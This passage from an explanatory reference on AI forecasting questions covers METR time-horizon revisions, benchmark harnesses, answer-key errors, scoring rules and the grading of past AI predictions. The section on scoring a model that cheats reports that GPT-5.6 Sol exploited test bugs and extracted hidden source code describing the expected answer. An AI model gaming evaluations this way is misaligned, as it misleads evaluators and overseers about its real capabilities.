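A threshold can also move after the question opens if the measurement behind it is revised. In January 2026, METR (2026) released TH1.1, a new version of its time horizon measurements. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, and more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer. GPT-4's measured horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. The ratios and thresholds in the table are calculated for this reference.

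| | Old edition (TH1) | January 2026 edition (TH1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| GPT-5 divided by GPT-4 | 25.6 | 61.1 |
| Threshold one such gap above GPT-5 | 59 hours | 218 hours |

Epoch AI used the old ratio, a 25-fold gain, to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4. To repeat that gain under the new edition, a model has to reach a horizon almost four times as long. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and considers them an improvement. Each set of values falls within or near the other's wide intervals, so neither ratio is clearly wrong.

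A forecasting question needs a clause that takes every score from one named version of the test. Dividing GPT-5's horizon on the new version by GPT-4's horizon on the old one gives a ratio of 40, which doesn't match the ratio on either version.

A question frozen to METR's old edition could never resolve on a newer model, because that edition covers only models from before December 2025. The new edition, in turn, lacks some older models. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models and left out GPT-3.5, which would have needed large changes to the software that connects the model to its tools. A threshold based on the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would therefore have to combine two editions. The safest approach is to calculate the threshold once, from a single edition, and to write the resulting number of hours into the question, along with the edition that must be used to measure later models.

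### A corrected mistake

About a month later METR changed its numbers again, this time to correct an error. The program that fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures had mistakenly penalised steep curves. This made all the curves too shallow and lengthened the horizons of the strongest models (METR, 2026). The correction on 3 March cut recent values by up to 20%.

METR revised its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to just under 12. The model would have met a 13-hour threshold on 20 February, when METR added it to its chart, but fallen below it 11 days later. A cut-off date settles such cases. For example, the resolver could use the value on METR's page 30 days after a model first appears there, and later changes wouldn't reopen the question. This rule would have taken the correction into account and still given forecasters a final resolution.

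A cut-off can't remove the uncertainty from METR's other choices. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from a handful of machine learning tasks on which the model did very well, and Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the horizon by up to 35%.

In one check, METR's analyst changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower. Without them, it dropped more steeply and reached 50% at a shorter task length. A model that did strictly better than Opus 4.6 could therefore miss a ten-hour threshold that Opus 4.6 passed.

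METR's intervals are wide enough to cover most of these alternatives. But most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizon, so a score slightly above a threshold deserves more suspicion than one slightly below. In a January post on the method's limitations, one of the original METR paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements (METR, 2026).

### How to score a model that cheats

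GPT-5.6 Sol has three time horizons. When METR (2026) tested it before release, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on its usual test software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

- If cheating counts as failure, the horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours.
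- If METR discards those attempts, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.

The 59-hour threshold from METR's old edition falls between the first two figures, and even the new edition's 218-hour threshold is below the last. Sol almost certainly did not repeat the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, since METR judged from other evidence that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so a clause that names that method would give the right answer.

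METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust, though, so a question should also specify what happens when the evaluator doubts its own number. The resolver could ignore that number and use a second measure named in the question as a fallback. For a time horizon, the fallback could be the ECI with its own threshold. The two thresholds won't match exactly, so the question writer has to set both before the question opens.

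Questions that depend on METR's measurements need a fallback. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so neither the 59-hour nor the 218-hour threshold can resolve properly until METR has longer tasks. METR also tests only some models. In May 2026 its page listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as models without a time horizon. A test takes at least one to two weeks, so the deadline for a model's score should be later than the deadline for its release.

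### Two harnesses for the same model

GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The difference comes from the *harness*, the software and settings used to run a model on a benchmark. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports the lower score for its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

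The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness five weeks before Astra's launch. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out each game repeatedly. When OpenAI turned on the two settings it uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

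The adapter gives a better idea of what the product can do, because people who use Astra in ChatGPT get the settings that OpenAI designed for it. ARC Prize's Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because no model gets special treatment. Either harness can be used to measure a generational gap, as long as both generations are tested with the same one.

A forecasting question about an ARC-AGI-3 score has to name the harness. At the launch, journalists compared scores from different harnesses. The news site TNW reports in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the comparison most people saw was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, a gap of 92 points. TNW had published it too. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra led by 55 points (the gaps are calculated for this reference). A threshold of 80% would resolve yes under the harness that gave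 Astra 99.9% and no under the Standard harness. The question should also name the set of games, since Sol's scores on the public and private sets differ. The resolver can look up the harness behind each result on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

A new harness can also change the measured gap between two models without anyone noticing. When METR moved from its own software, Vivaria, to the widely used Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. The ratio between them roughly doubled, from 13 to 27 (calculated for this reference). METR attributes part of such differences to chance, and on the new tasks the two programs gave very similar results for the three models it compared. But when two models' horizons shift in opposite directions, even small shifts combine into a larger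 change in the ratio between them.

### Tests with wrong answers

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark. A month later it released a second version, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Models ranked in much the same order on the new version, but Bogaart and colleagues reported higher scores across the board.

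Errors in a benchmark's answer key would hardly affect a question about which model leads. They could decide a question about a percentage, because a model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit when the key is wrong. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on Tier 4, the hardest part, on the day the new version of the benchmark came out. If somebody had asked whether any model would pass 80% by the end of June, but hadn't said which version counted, the resolver would have had to choose between the old one and the new one.

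Epoch AI keeps the old results on a separate page, so a clause that freezes the edition can work, but the old edition also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January it repaired two Tier 4 problems and, for one of them, reran only the models that had already scored above 10%. Epoch AI didn't retest weaker models on that problem, so a gap measured from one of them may be slightly too large. The new version has 43 Tier 4 problems, so each is worth 2.3 percentage points (calculated for this reference).

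For a question about the gap between an old and a new model, the best clause uses the newest edition on which both have scores, so that the gap and the threshold come from the same problems. A question with a fixed percentage should stay with the edition that was current when it opened, because an easier edition would make that percentage easier to reach.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in 2024, and companies routinely reported scores on it when they released a model. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the test was increasingly contaminated, meaning that material from it had entered the models' training, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are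 broken. A forecasting question that had named SWE-bench Pro as its fallback would have replaced one faulty test with another.

A discredited benchmark can still resolve a question. If the question asks when a model will score 90% on SWE-bench Verified, the resolver only needs a published score of 90%. Contamination makes that score more likely, but forecasters can take this into account, and switching benchmarks halfway would be unfair to those who did. A fallback is easier to justify when the question asks about programming ability and uses the benchmark only as evidence. The fallback should be a different kind of measure, such as a time horizon or an index of many benchmarks, because another set of programming tasks may well fail for the same reasons.

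### When to annul the question

If both the named test and the fallback fail, the resolver can annul the question. As with the missing benchmark results for GPT-4.5, this is fair only if the reason for the failure is unrelated to the answer. A clause that annuls whenever METR publishes no reliable time horizon would be unfair to forecasters who expected a strong model, because a reliable figure is most likely to be missing when the model is very strong and those forecasters would have won.

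The condition also has to be in the rules from the start. The Manifold market on Claude 3.5 Opus and GPT-5 had a careful clause for noise but no clear one for a model that never came out, and Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus. In July 2025 the market's creator ruled that Claude Opus 4 couldn't take its place and that the market would probably resolve as N/A. One trader objected that the market should resolve No, because even the best version of Opus 4 was rated 1421 on Arena, against 1432 for GPT-5.

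The creator's reading was closer to the question, which compared two named models, only one of which had a score. The trader still had a point about the models, since a stronger successor had failed to beat GPT-5. A rule such as "resolves No if Claude 3.5 Opus isn't on the leaderboard within six months of GPT-5" would have settled the matter before anyone placed a bet.

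## Scoring the forecasts

Once a question has resolved, a *scoring rule* turns each forecast and the outcome into a number, so that people can compare forecasters over many questions. A single outcome isn't enough to judge a forecast of 80%, because one in five events given that chance should fail to happen.

Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if every other forecast does worse on average. A rule that awards the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome is not proper, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows with a die. Somebody who believes that a six has a 17% chance would average 0.72 points by saying 17% and 0.80 points by saying 5%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

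### Three proper scores

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives formulas for the three most common rules. The *Brier score* is for yes/no questions:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability of yes, and y is 1 if the question resolves yes and 0 if it resolves no. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. To see that the rule is proper, suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but says p. The score she expects is

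q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on what she says, and it is smallest when p equals q.

The *logarithmic score* uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(p of the actual outcome)

As with the Brier score, a lower logarithmic score is better. (Metaculus drops the minus sign, so higher is better on its site.) The logarithmic score penalizes misplaced certainty much more than the Brier score does. Moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if she is wrong. Metaculus prefers this rule because the site's goal is to forecast rare, consequential events, for which the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters.

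Many capability questions ask for a number, such as the highest ECI score of the year. Forecasters then give a whole distribution, a curve that spreads their probability over the possible values. The logarithmic score still works if the height of the curve at the actual outcome takes the place of the probability. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) uses the whole curve:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

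F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or less. The term 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the actual outcome y is x or less, and 0 otherwise. The squared difference is therefore the Brier score for the yes/no question "Will the outcome be x or less?", and the integral adds up these scores over every possible threshold x.

The documentation of a software library, scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, gives a second form of the same score:

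CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E stands for the average. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, and the second offsets part of the penalty for expressing uncertainty with a wide forecast. If the forecast is a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the size of the error. The score is in the units of the question, here ECI points.

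### Half a point on the ECI

Suppose somebody forecasts that the frontier score on a given date will follow a normal distribution with a mean of 165 and a standard deviation of 2. The threshold is 163.24, which is GPT-5's score plus the difference between the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is 0.88 standard deviations below the mean, so the forecast implies an 81% chance that the frontier score will be above the threshold.

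If the frontier ends at 163.0, the yes/no question resolves no, and the Brier score is 0.81² = 0.66. If it ends at 163.5, the question resolves yes, and the score is 0.19² = 0.04.

For the CRPS of a normal forecast, Gneiting gives a formula that needs no integration. With μ for the mean, σ for the standard deviation and z = (y − μ)/σ, it is

CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. An outcome of 163.0 gives z = −1, which makes the three terms in the brackets 0.683, 0.484 and −0.564. Their sum is 0.602, and multiplying it by 2 gives a score of 1.20. The table, calculated for this reference, compares the scores.

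| Score (lower is better) | Frontier ends at 163.0 | Frontier ends at 163.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, yes/no question | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Logarithmic score, yes/no question | 1.66 | 0.21 |
| Logarithmic score, whole distribution | 2.11 | 1.89 |
| CRPS, whole distribution | 1.20 | 0.90 |

The forecast is the same in both columns and the outcomes are only half a point apart, yet the Brier score changes by a factor of 18. The CRPS changes little because only the thresholds between 163.0 and 163.5 resolve differently. The Brier score falls by about 0.62 at each of those thresholds, which over half a point accounts for the whole 0.31 difference between the two CRPS values. The yes/no question uses only one of those thresholds.

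Scoring a yes/no question can rank the less accurate of two forecasters higher. Suppose a second person expects 160, also with a standard deviation of 2, and so gives only a 5% chance of crossing the threshold. If the frontier ends at 163.0, she was three points off and the first forecaster was two points off. Her Brier score is still better, at 0.003 to his 0.66. His CRPS is better, at 1.2 to her 2.0 (calculated for this reference).

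The Brier score is still fair. It is proper, so neither forecaster could have expected to gain by reporting a probability they didn't believe, and luck evens out over enough unrelated questions. But when progress is smooth, the frontier stays near any threshold worth asking about for a long time, and a half-point margin is well within the error of the benchmark scores. A single Brier score from a close call is therefore very weak evidence of who understood the trend.

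### When one level matters

For some purposes, the difference between 163.0 and 163.5 matters. Suppose a company has promised to have a safeguard in place before any model passes 163.24, and the safeguard takes six months to build. To decide whether to start now, the company needs the probability of a crossing. Whether the frontier then reaches 166 or 172 doesn't affect that decision, but the CRPS would penalise a forecaster for confusing the two. A yes/no question scored with the Brier score suits this decision better.

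A question writer can also ask for the whole distribution and score it twice, once with the CRPS and once with the Brier score at the level that matters. The forecaster does no extra work, because the distribution already includes the probability of crossing that level.

The scale must be wide enough for the distribution, though. Metaculus' *What will be the difference between the Arena Score of o3* (2025) asked how far o3 would be ahead of the next best model on Arena, on a scale from −30 to 30 points. Forecasters as a group put 12.5% of their probability below the scale and 38.5% above it, so more than half was outside the range. Metaculus scores an outcome outside the range like a yes/no question, so each forecaster would have received the same score whether o3 led by 31 points or 100.

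### Eighteen thresholds on one trend

A question can also provide more information if it has many thresholds. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* has eighteen, from 6 to 50 hours, and every threshold that the best model exceeds resolves yes. At one point traders gave a 98% chance of exceeding 6 hours, 71% for 16, 53% for 20 and 5% for 50.

The year's best horizon resolves all eighteen questions, so they shouldn't be treated as eighteen separate tests of the crowd. Traders thought it more likely than not that the horizon would exceed each of the nine thresholds up to 20 hours. If the best horizon turned out to be 15 hours, they would be wrong about four of them at once (16, 18, 19 and 20 hours). If those four questions were independent, the chance of being wrong on all of them would be 0.29 × 0.35 × 0.41 × 0.47, or 2%, and the result would look like a remarkable failure. But any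 horizon of 16 hours or less makes all four fail together, and the traders gave that a 29% chance (calculated for this reference).

In an earlier market, Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, knowing the doubling time would be enough to answer the question for every threshold. The market's description gives the doubling time needed to reach each threshold from GPT-5's 2.28 hours. A horizon of 6 hours requires a doubling every 9 months, 12 hours every 5.3 months, and 24 hours every 3.7 months.

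Asking about several thresholds shows how uncertain a forecaster is. One trader asked roughly a dozen METR employees how likely the time horizon was to exceed 16 hours and 32 hours, if METR still reported a comparable number. Their average probabilities were 68% and 29%, while the market's prices were 71% and 23%. The employees were slightly less sure than the market that the horizon would pass 16 hours, but thought a horizon above 32 hours was more likely. A single threshold would not have shown both differences. But if the horizon is 40 hours at the end of the year and the employees beat the market on the 32-hour threshold, that still counts as only one success, even if more thresholds are added between 20 and 40 hours.

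Luck is hard to remove from forecaster rankings even when the questions are unrelated, and harder when they are correlated. Metaculus first ranked people by their average score relative to other forecasters, and the top places went to people who had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. The site now treats anyone with fewer than 40 questions as if they had scored zero on the missing ones. In its tournaments, it also changes the weight of questions that are highly correlated with others. Without such weights, a forecaster with one correct hunch about the doubling time could get nearly half of the 40 questions from a single market. The CRPS avoids this problem because it combines every threshold into one score.

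### Scoring before the deadline

A question about whether a model will pass a threshold by 31 December can resolve yes in March but can't resolve no until the year is over, so any such questions that have resolved by summer will have resolved yes. Manifold's market on the best horizon works this way, since its answers can resolve early if they are passed early.

Suppose ten unrelated questions of this kind each have a 50% chance of resolving yes, and by June three have done so. An optimist who said 90% on all ten has a Brier score of 0.01 on those three, while a forecaster who said 50% has 0.25. By December, two more have resolved yes and the other five have resolved no. The optimist's average is now 0.41, and the other forecaster's is still 0.25. The June comparison covered few questions, and it also favored the optimist because it left out all five that later resolved no.

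The same bias can arise within one question if people update their forecasts. Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over the time the question is open, which rewards people for being right early. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model crosses the threshold at midyear, a 20% chance that one crosses at the end of the year, and a 60% chance that none does. The honest forecast in January is 40%. Suppose also that the average covers only the time until resolution and that the forecaster updates at midyear. The January forecast then counts fully if the question resolves at midyear, but counts for half if it runs to December. The weight on yes is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and the weight on no is half of 0.6, which is also 0.3, so the forecaster does best by saying 50% in January (calculated for this reference).

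When a question resolves early, Metaculus restores the incentive to forecast honestly by still counting the remaining days and scoring each as zero. Metaculus gives the example of a question about whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. Without this rule, people could forecast nearly 100% at first and lower their forecasts towards the end.

As a side effect, scores can look poor even when the final forecast was good. On the Metaculus question about the announcement of GPT-5, the crowd's last median was 14 August 2025, one week late. Its "baseline" score, which compares it with a forecast that treats all dates as equally likely, was only 7.0; a perfect score on a yes/no question is 100. The question had opened in March 2023 and was due to close in May 2026, so 280 of its 1,156 days counted as zero (calculated for this reference), and for much of the remaining time the crowd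 had expected GPT-5 too soon. The crowd still scored 59.2 on the "peer" score, which compares it with the individual forecasters, so most of them had done considerably worse.

### How forecasts of time horizons did

In July 2025, a few weeks before GPT-5 came out, an analyst posted a forecast of its time horizon on LessWrong. o3's horizon was about 1.5 hours, and the recent trend was a doubling every four months. GPT-5 was due about four months after o3, so extrapolating the trend gave 3 hours. He expected the model to fall slightly below the trend and set his median at 2.75 hours. (His first version had said 3.5 hours, because he had misremembered o3's horizon as 2 hours.) He also said in advance that a horizon of more than 6 hours would change his mind, because it would be far above the trend.

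METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to a reader's comment reproduced on the technology news aggregator frontpage, the median forecast on Manifold had also been about 2 hours and 45 minutes, and the day before the release traders gave about a 35% chance to a result this low.

The forecast was 28 minutes too high, which is a little over a quarter of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the rate the analyst had assumed (calculated for this reference). The commenter correctly called the result below expectations, but a result that low or lower had a 35% chance, so it was not unusual. Wildeford considered the same result very much in line with past trends. Both judgments are compatible because the crowd's median and the trend were only a month apart.

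METR's interval for GPT-5, from 1 to 4.5 hours, was also far wider than the forecast's error. METR's January 2026 edition puts GPT-5 at 214 minutes, so the forecast of 165 minutes was 49 minutes too low by that estimate. This is a larger error than under the earlier estimate, when the forecast was too high. Nobody can tell from this one case whether the analyst was too optimistic or too pessimistic about GPT-5.

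The next forecast, Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?*, missed by more. At one point traders gave 57% to a horizon between 6 and 8 hours, 25% to one between 4 and 6, and 13% to one between 8 and 16. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, so the correct range was 8 to 16 hours. The logarithmic score for 13% is 2.04. In a later copy of the market, traders gave the correct range 92%, which scores 0.08 (both scores calculated for this reference). But METR had probably published its first figure for Opus 4.6 by then, so only the earlier prices are useful for testing foresight.

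This market also shows that the logarithmic score gives no credit for coming close. Traders put 57% on 6 to 8 hours, the range next to the correct one. If they had put that 57% on less than 2 hours instead, their score would have been the same, because it depends only on the 13% they gave the correct range. Metaculus calls such scores local, and scores that do give credit for coming close, like the CRPS, global. It surveyed its users about which they preferred for questions with a numerical answer. The result was split, and Metaculus kept the local score because it is simpler. A global score seems better for questions about a smooth trend, where a near miss usually means that the forecaster had nearly the right growth rate.

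Forecasters should apply the CRPS to the logarithm of the horizon, not to hours or minutes. On a scale of minutes, the latest forecasts would outweigh all the earlier ones just because horizons have grown. If the traders' forecast is taken as 7 hours, the middle of their favourite range, it was off by 5 hours, more than ten times the analyst's error of 28 minutes. In doublings, the errors are 0.78 and 0.27, so the traders' error was about three times as large (calculated for this reference).

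The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, asked about a stricter measure, the best time horizon at an 80% success rate. Its 2026 forecasts had medians of 3 to 3.5 hours, and by 8 May 2026 the best measured value was 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record can't fall unless METR revises it, so a median of 3 hours was too low for any later date. If the record doubled every four months, it would reach 3.5 hours three weeks later (calculated for this reference).

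### A forecast for SWE-bench Verified

In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026. They fitted a trend line to the best models' Arena ratings by release date, then fitted an S-shaped curve relating ratings to benchmark scores. In a test on 38 older models and six other benchmarks, the method's typical error in predicting frontier scores was 9.5 percentage points.

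"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" gives two forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified because scores depend so much on the software around a model. With the paper's own simple software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks, while the best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2%. The forecasts for January 2026 were 54% with simple software and 87% with the best available.

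The lower forecast was too low. By August 2025, five months before the forecast's target date, Claude Opus 4 had reached 67.6% with a minimal set of tools. These weren't the tools that Pimpale and colleagues had used, so this isn't a strict test. The higher forecast overestimated progress, since GPT-5 scored 74.9% at its launch in August and Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, about six points below the forecast.

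Pimpale and colleagues warned that their method might be too conservative because it didn't account for reasoning models. That warning fits the lower forecast but not the higher one, 87%. The higher forecast was off by six points, which is well within the method's usual error and fairly good for a number forecast about a year ahead. But as an answer to "will any system reach 85% by January 2026?", it would have counted as wrong.

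### Gary Marcus's predictions for 2024

Most predictions about AI come without probabilities or thresholds. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the claims that companies make for language models, made seven for 2024:

- 7 to 10 models at the level of GPT-4
- no massive advance ("no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5")
- price wars
- very little lasting advantage for any company
- no robust solution to hallucinations (a model's false statements)
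- modest lasting adoption by companies
- modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways

Marcus claimed to have got all seven predictions right. At his request, a critic on LessWrong scored each one by asking whether it or its opposite looked more correct in hindsight. The critic gave full marks for price wars and hallucinations, 0.8 for the lack of lasting advantage, 0.35 for the number of models, 0.1 for profits, and nothing for the other two, for a total of 3.25 out of 7. He added that somebody could argue for 4 and, at a stretch, 5.

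The fiercest dispute was over whether 2024 had brought a massive advance. The critic thought it obviously had, in the form of reasoning models, and pointed out that OpenAI had published results for o3 in December. Marcus replied that he had explicitly named GPT-5 as a yardstick when almost everyone thought it was imminent, that it hadn't come, and that he had received no credit.

Marcus had a point about the crowd. Another reader looked up the old markets and found that in January 2024 they gave a 76% chance of a GPT-5 before January 2025. GPT-5 wasn't released by then, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.58. A 40% forecast would have had a better (lower) score of 0.16 (calculated for this reference). Marcus never gave a probability, so his forecast can't be scored against the market's.

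But the prediction's main clause was about an advance, with GPT-5 only in brackets. In December 2024, o1 passed the ECI threshold for a jump as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so by that measure there was a massive advance and no GPT-5. *AGI isn't coming in 2025* (Marcus, 2025) describes o3 as a real advance in some domains but probably not the leap people would expect from the name GPT-5. That view is defensible, and it moves the dispute to how large a leap the name implies, which nobody had specified. One reader noted that the grade would flip if OpenAI had called a reasoning model GPT-5, and would have given the advance most of the weight. Another proposed a mark of up to 0.2, which the critic accepted as reasonable.

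Marcus's forecast of 7 to 10 GPT-4-level models had a different problem. The critic counted more than 20, using training compute as a rough guide. Marcus agreed that his range was too low but said that people had been surprised at the time by how many he predicted. A third reader replied that 7 to 10 had looked conservative among the people he talked to, and that Marcus would have won the point by saying "7 or more".

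Marcus was in effect asking for a peer score, which compares a forecaster with other forecasters, while the critic had compared his forecast with the outcome. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a peer score needs a record of what the other forecasters predicted. Without one, the two sides remembered those predictions differently.

Some of the remaining disagreements were about definitions. The critic counted the chipmaker Nvidia's earnings as AI profits. Marcus thought this was wrong, and at least one reader who was otherwise unsympathetic to him agreed. Marcus also objected that a company that tries out AI hasn't adopted it.

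Part marks are better than a forced choice between true and false when only one half of a prediction comes true. However, they let vague predictions do well. A statement that could mean three things will usually be right in at least one sense, and a sympathetic grader will give it half a mark. Part marks also don't account for the forecaster's confidence. In January 2025, Marcus wrote that GPT-5 "may well not" come out that year, and it came out in August. If he meant a 30% chance of a release, his Brier score is 0.49, and if he meant 60%, it is 0.16 (calculated for this reference).

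Four of the seven predictions rested on one judgment about competition. If many companies can build a model as good as GPT-4, then price wars, thin profits and the lack of a lasting advantage are all likely to follow. A score of 7 out of 7 or 3.25 out of 7 counts these four predictions as separate tests.

One reader suggested that Marcus could have predicted instead that no system released in 2024 would, through larger-scale training, improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The reader thought this version of Marcus's second prediction would have been fairly clearly correct, though also uncontroversial among the people the reader knew.

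### Grading by pace

A forecast of a whole path can be right about the direction and wrong about the speed. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in spring 2025, described very rapid progress with target scores along the way, and its creators have graded it by *pace*, the progress that occurred as a share of the progress they had forecast for the same period:

pace = actual gain / forecast gain

For example, AI agents in the scenario reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. The best actual score was about 64% when the scenario was published and about 75% after GPT-5's launch. The forecast gain was 21 points and the actual gain was 11, so progress was 52% as fast as forecast (calculated for this reference).

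Measuring pace gives more information than a yes/no question with a threshold of 85%, which would have recorded only that the forecast failed. It also gives a revised date. If progress continues at about half the forecast pace, something that the scenario placed two years after publication will take about four. Like the CRPS, pace hardly changes when an outcome moves from just below a threshold to just above it. If a forecaster expected the frontier to go from 150 to 165 on the ECI, an outcome of 163.0 is a pace of 87%, and one of 163.5 is 90% (calculated for this reference).

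The measured pace depends on the scale. Converting scores to log-odds lowers the pace on SWE-bench from 52% to 45% (calculated for this reference). The choice of benchmark matters even more. On OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, the scenario had 65% for mid-2025 and the best reported score in early August was 60%, much nearer the target than on SWE-bench. Someone who chooses several benchmarks after seeing the results can get almost any average.

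The forecast path also has to be fixed in advance, because a model that allows many paths will usually have one that still fits the results and makes the forecast look respectable. A graph published with the scenario showed the 80% time horizon reaching 4 hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, which one reader called strong evidence against the forecast. One of the forecasters replied that the curve was a simplified version of their model, and that GPT-5 didn't strongly contradict the full model's central path to very capable AI in 2027. He accepted that it was reasonable to judge the forecasters by the graph.

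Pace is also not a proper scoring rule, because it doesn't use probabilities. Somebody who thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely has to draw a single line, and she gets the same grade as somebody who was certain of that line. Pace is best used alongside a proper score, to describe how a forecast went wrong. A revised date based on pace also assumes that the pace will stay constant, which is risky for a scenario like *AI 2027*, in which progress speeds up once AI systems begin to do AI research. If the speed-up comes late, the early pace will make the revised date too late, and if it never comes, the revised date will be too early.

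## Telling a jump from a continuing trend

If AI progress sped up as it does in *AI 2027*, frontier scores would climb well above the earlier trend line. Some forecasts are only about whether progress will leap, plateau or continue on trend. To settle them, a resolver needs to measure how far a model departs from the trend.

AI Impacts, a research project, used such a number in its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a study of sudden advances in the history of technology. It measured each advance by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. Ten advances each equaled more than a hundred years. One was the first nuclear weapons, whose explosive power per kilogram was several thousand years ahead of the trend.

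For AI models the unit is months, but the method is the same:

1. Fit a trend line to the frontier scores from before the release.
2. Extend the line to the release date.
3. Subtract the line's value from the new model's score.
4. Divide the remainder by the line's slope, which converts points into time.
5. Compare the remainder with the usual scatter of models around the line.

### GPT-6 Astra against the trend

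GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI, and the frontier has since risen by about 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra came out 392 days after GPT-5, so the expected score was

150 + 14 × 392/365 = 165.0

Astra's 167 is two points above the trend. At 14 points a year, that put the model about seven weeks ahead (calculated for this reference).

Starting from GPT-5 works as a shortcut because GPT-5 lies almost exactly on the line. Epoch AI's line, fitted to all 13 records, gives 165.29 for 3 September 2026, which puts Astra six weeks ahead. The newest model in that fit is Claude Fable 5, from June, so Astra's own score couldn't have raised the line.

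Epoch AI also gives a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model, which allows for error in the slope and scatter around the line. For Astra's launch date, the interval is 162.0 to 170.8, and Astra's score is well inside it. A model would have had to be almost five months ahead of the line to score above the interval (calculated for this reference). The test can rule out a big leap, but it can't distinguish a leap of two or three months from ordinary variation.

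Lee's early figure of 166 puts Astra less than three weeks ahead of the trend line. Astra's November score of 169 seems to put it three months ahead, but only because that score comes from a later edition of the index than the line (calculated for this reference).

This problem affects the best candidate for a recent jump, Claude Fable 5.2. Its score of 174 in November 2026 is 6.1 points above the September line, which puts it five months ahead of the trend and just outside the interval. If the newer edition raised its score by two points, as it did Astra's, the lead shrinks to three and a half months and the score falls back inside the interval (calculated for this reference). The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI. That makes a lucky score less likely, although the two models share many benchmarks and any errors in them. Settling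 whether Fable 5.2 was a jump would require refitting the whole line on the new edition.

### The size of a jump depends on the earlier trend

OpenAI's o1 is a much clearer case. The table shows the test results for three models, using only earlier records for each. The trend for o1 excludes o1-mini, which had introduced the same reasoning method three months earlier. All figures were calculated for this reference from Epoch AI's September 2026 scores.

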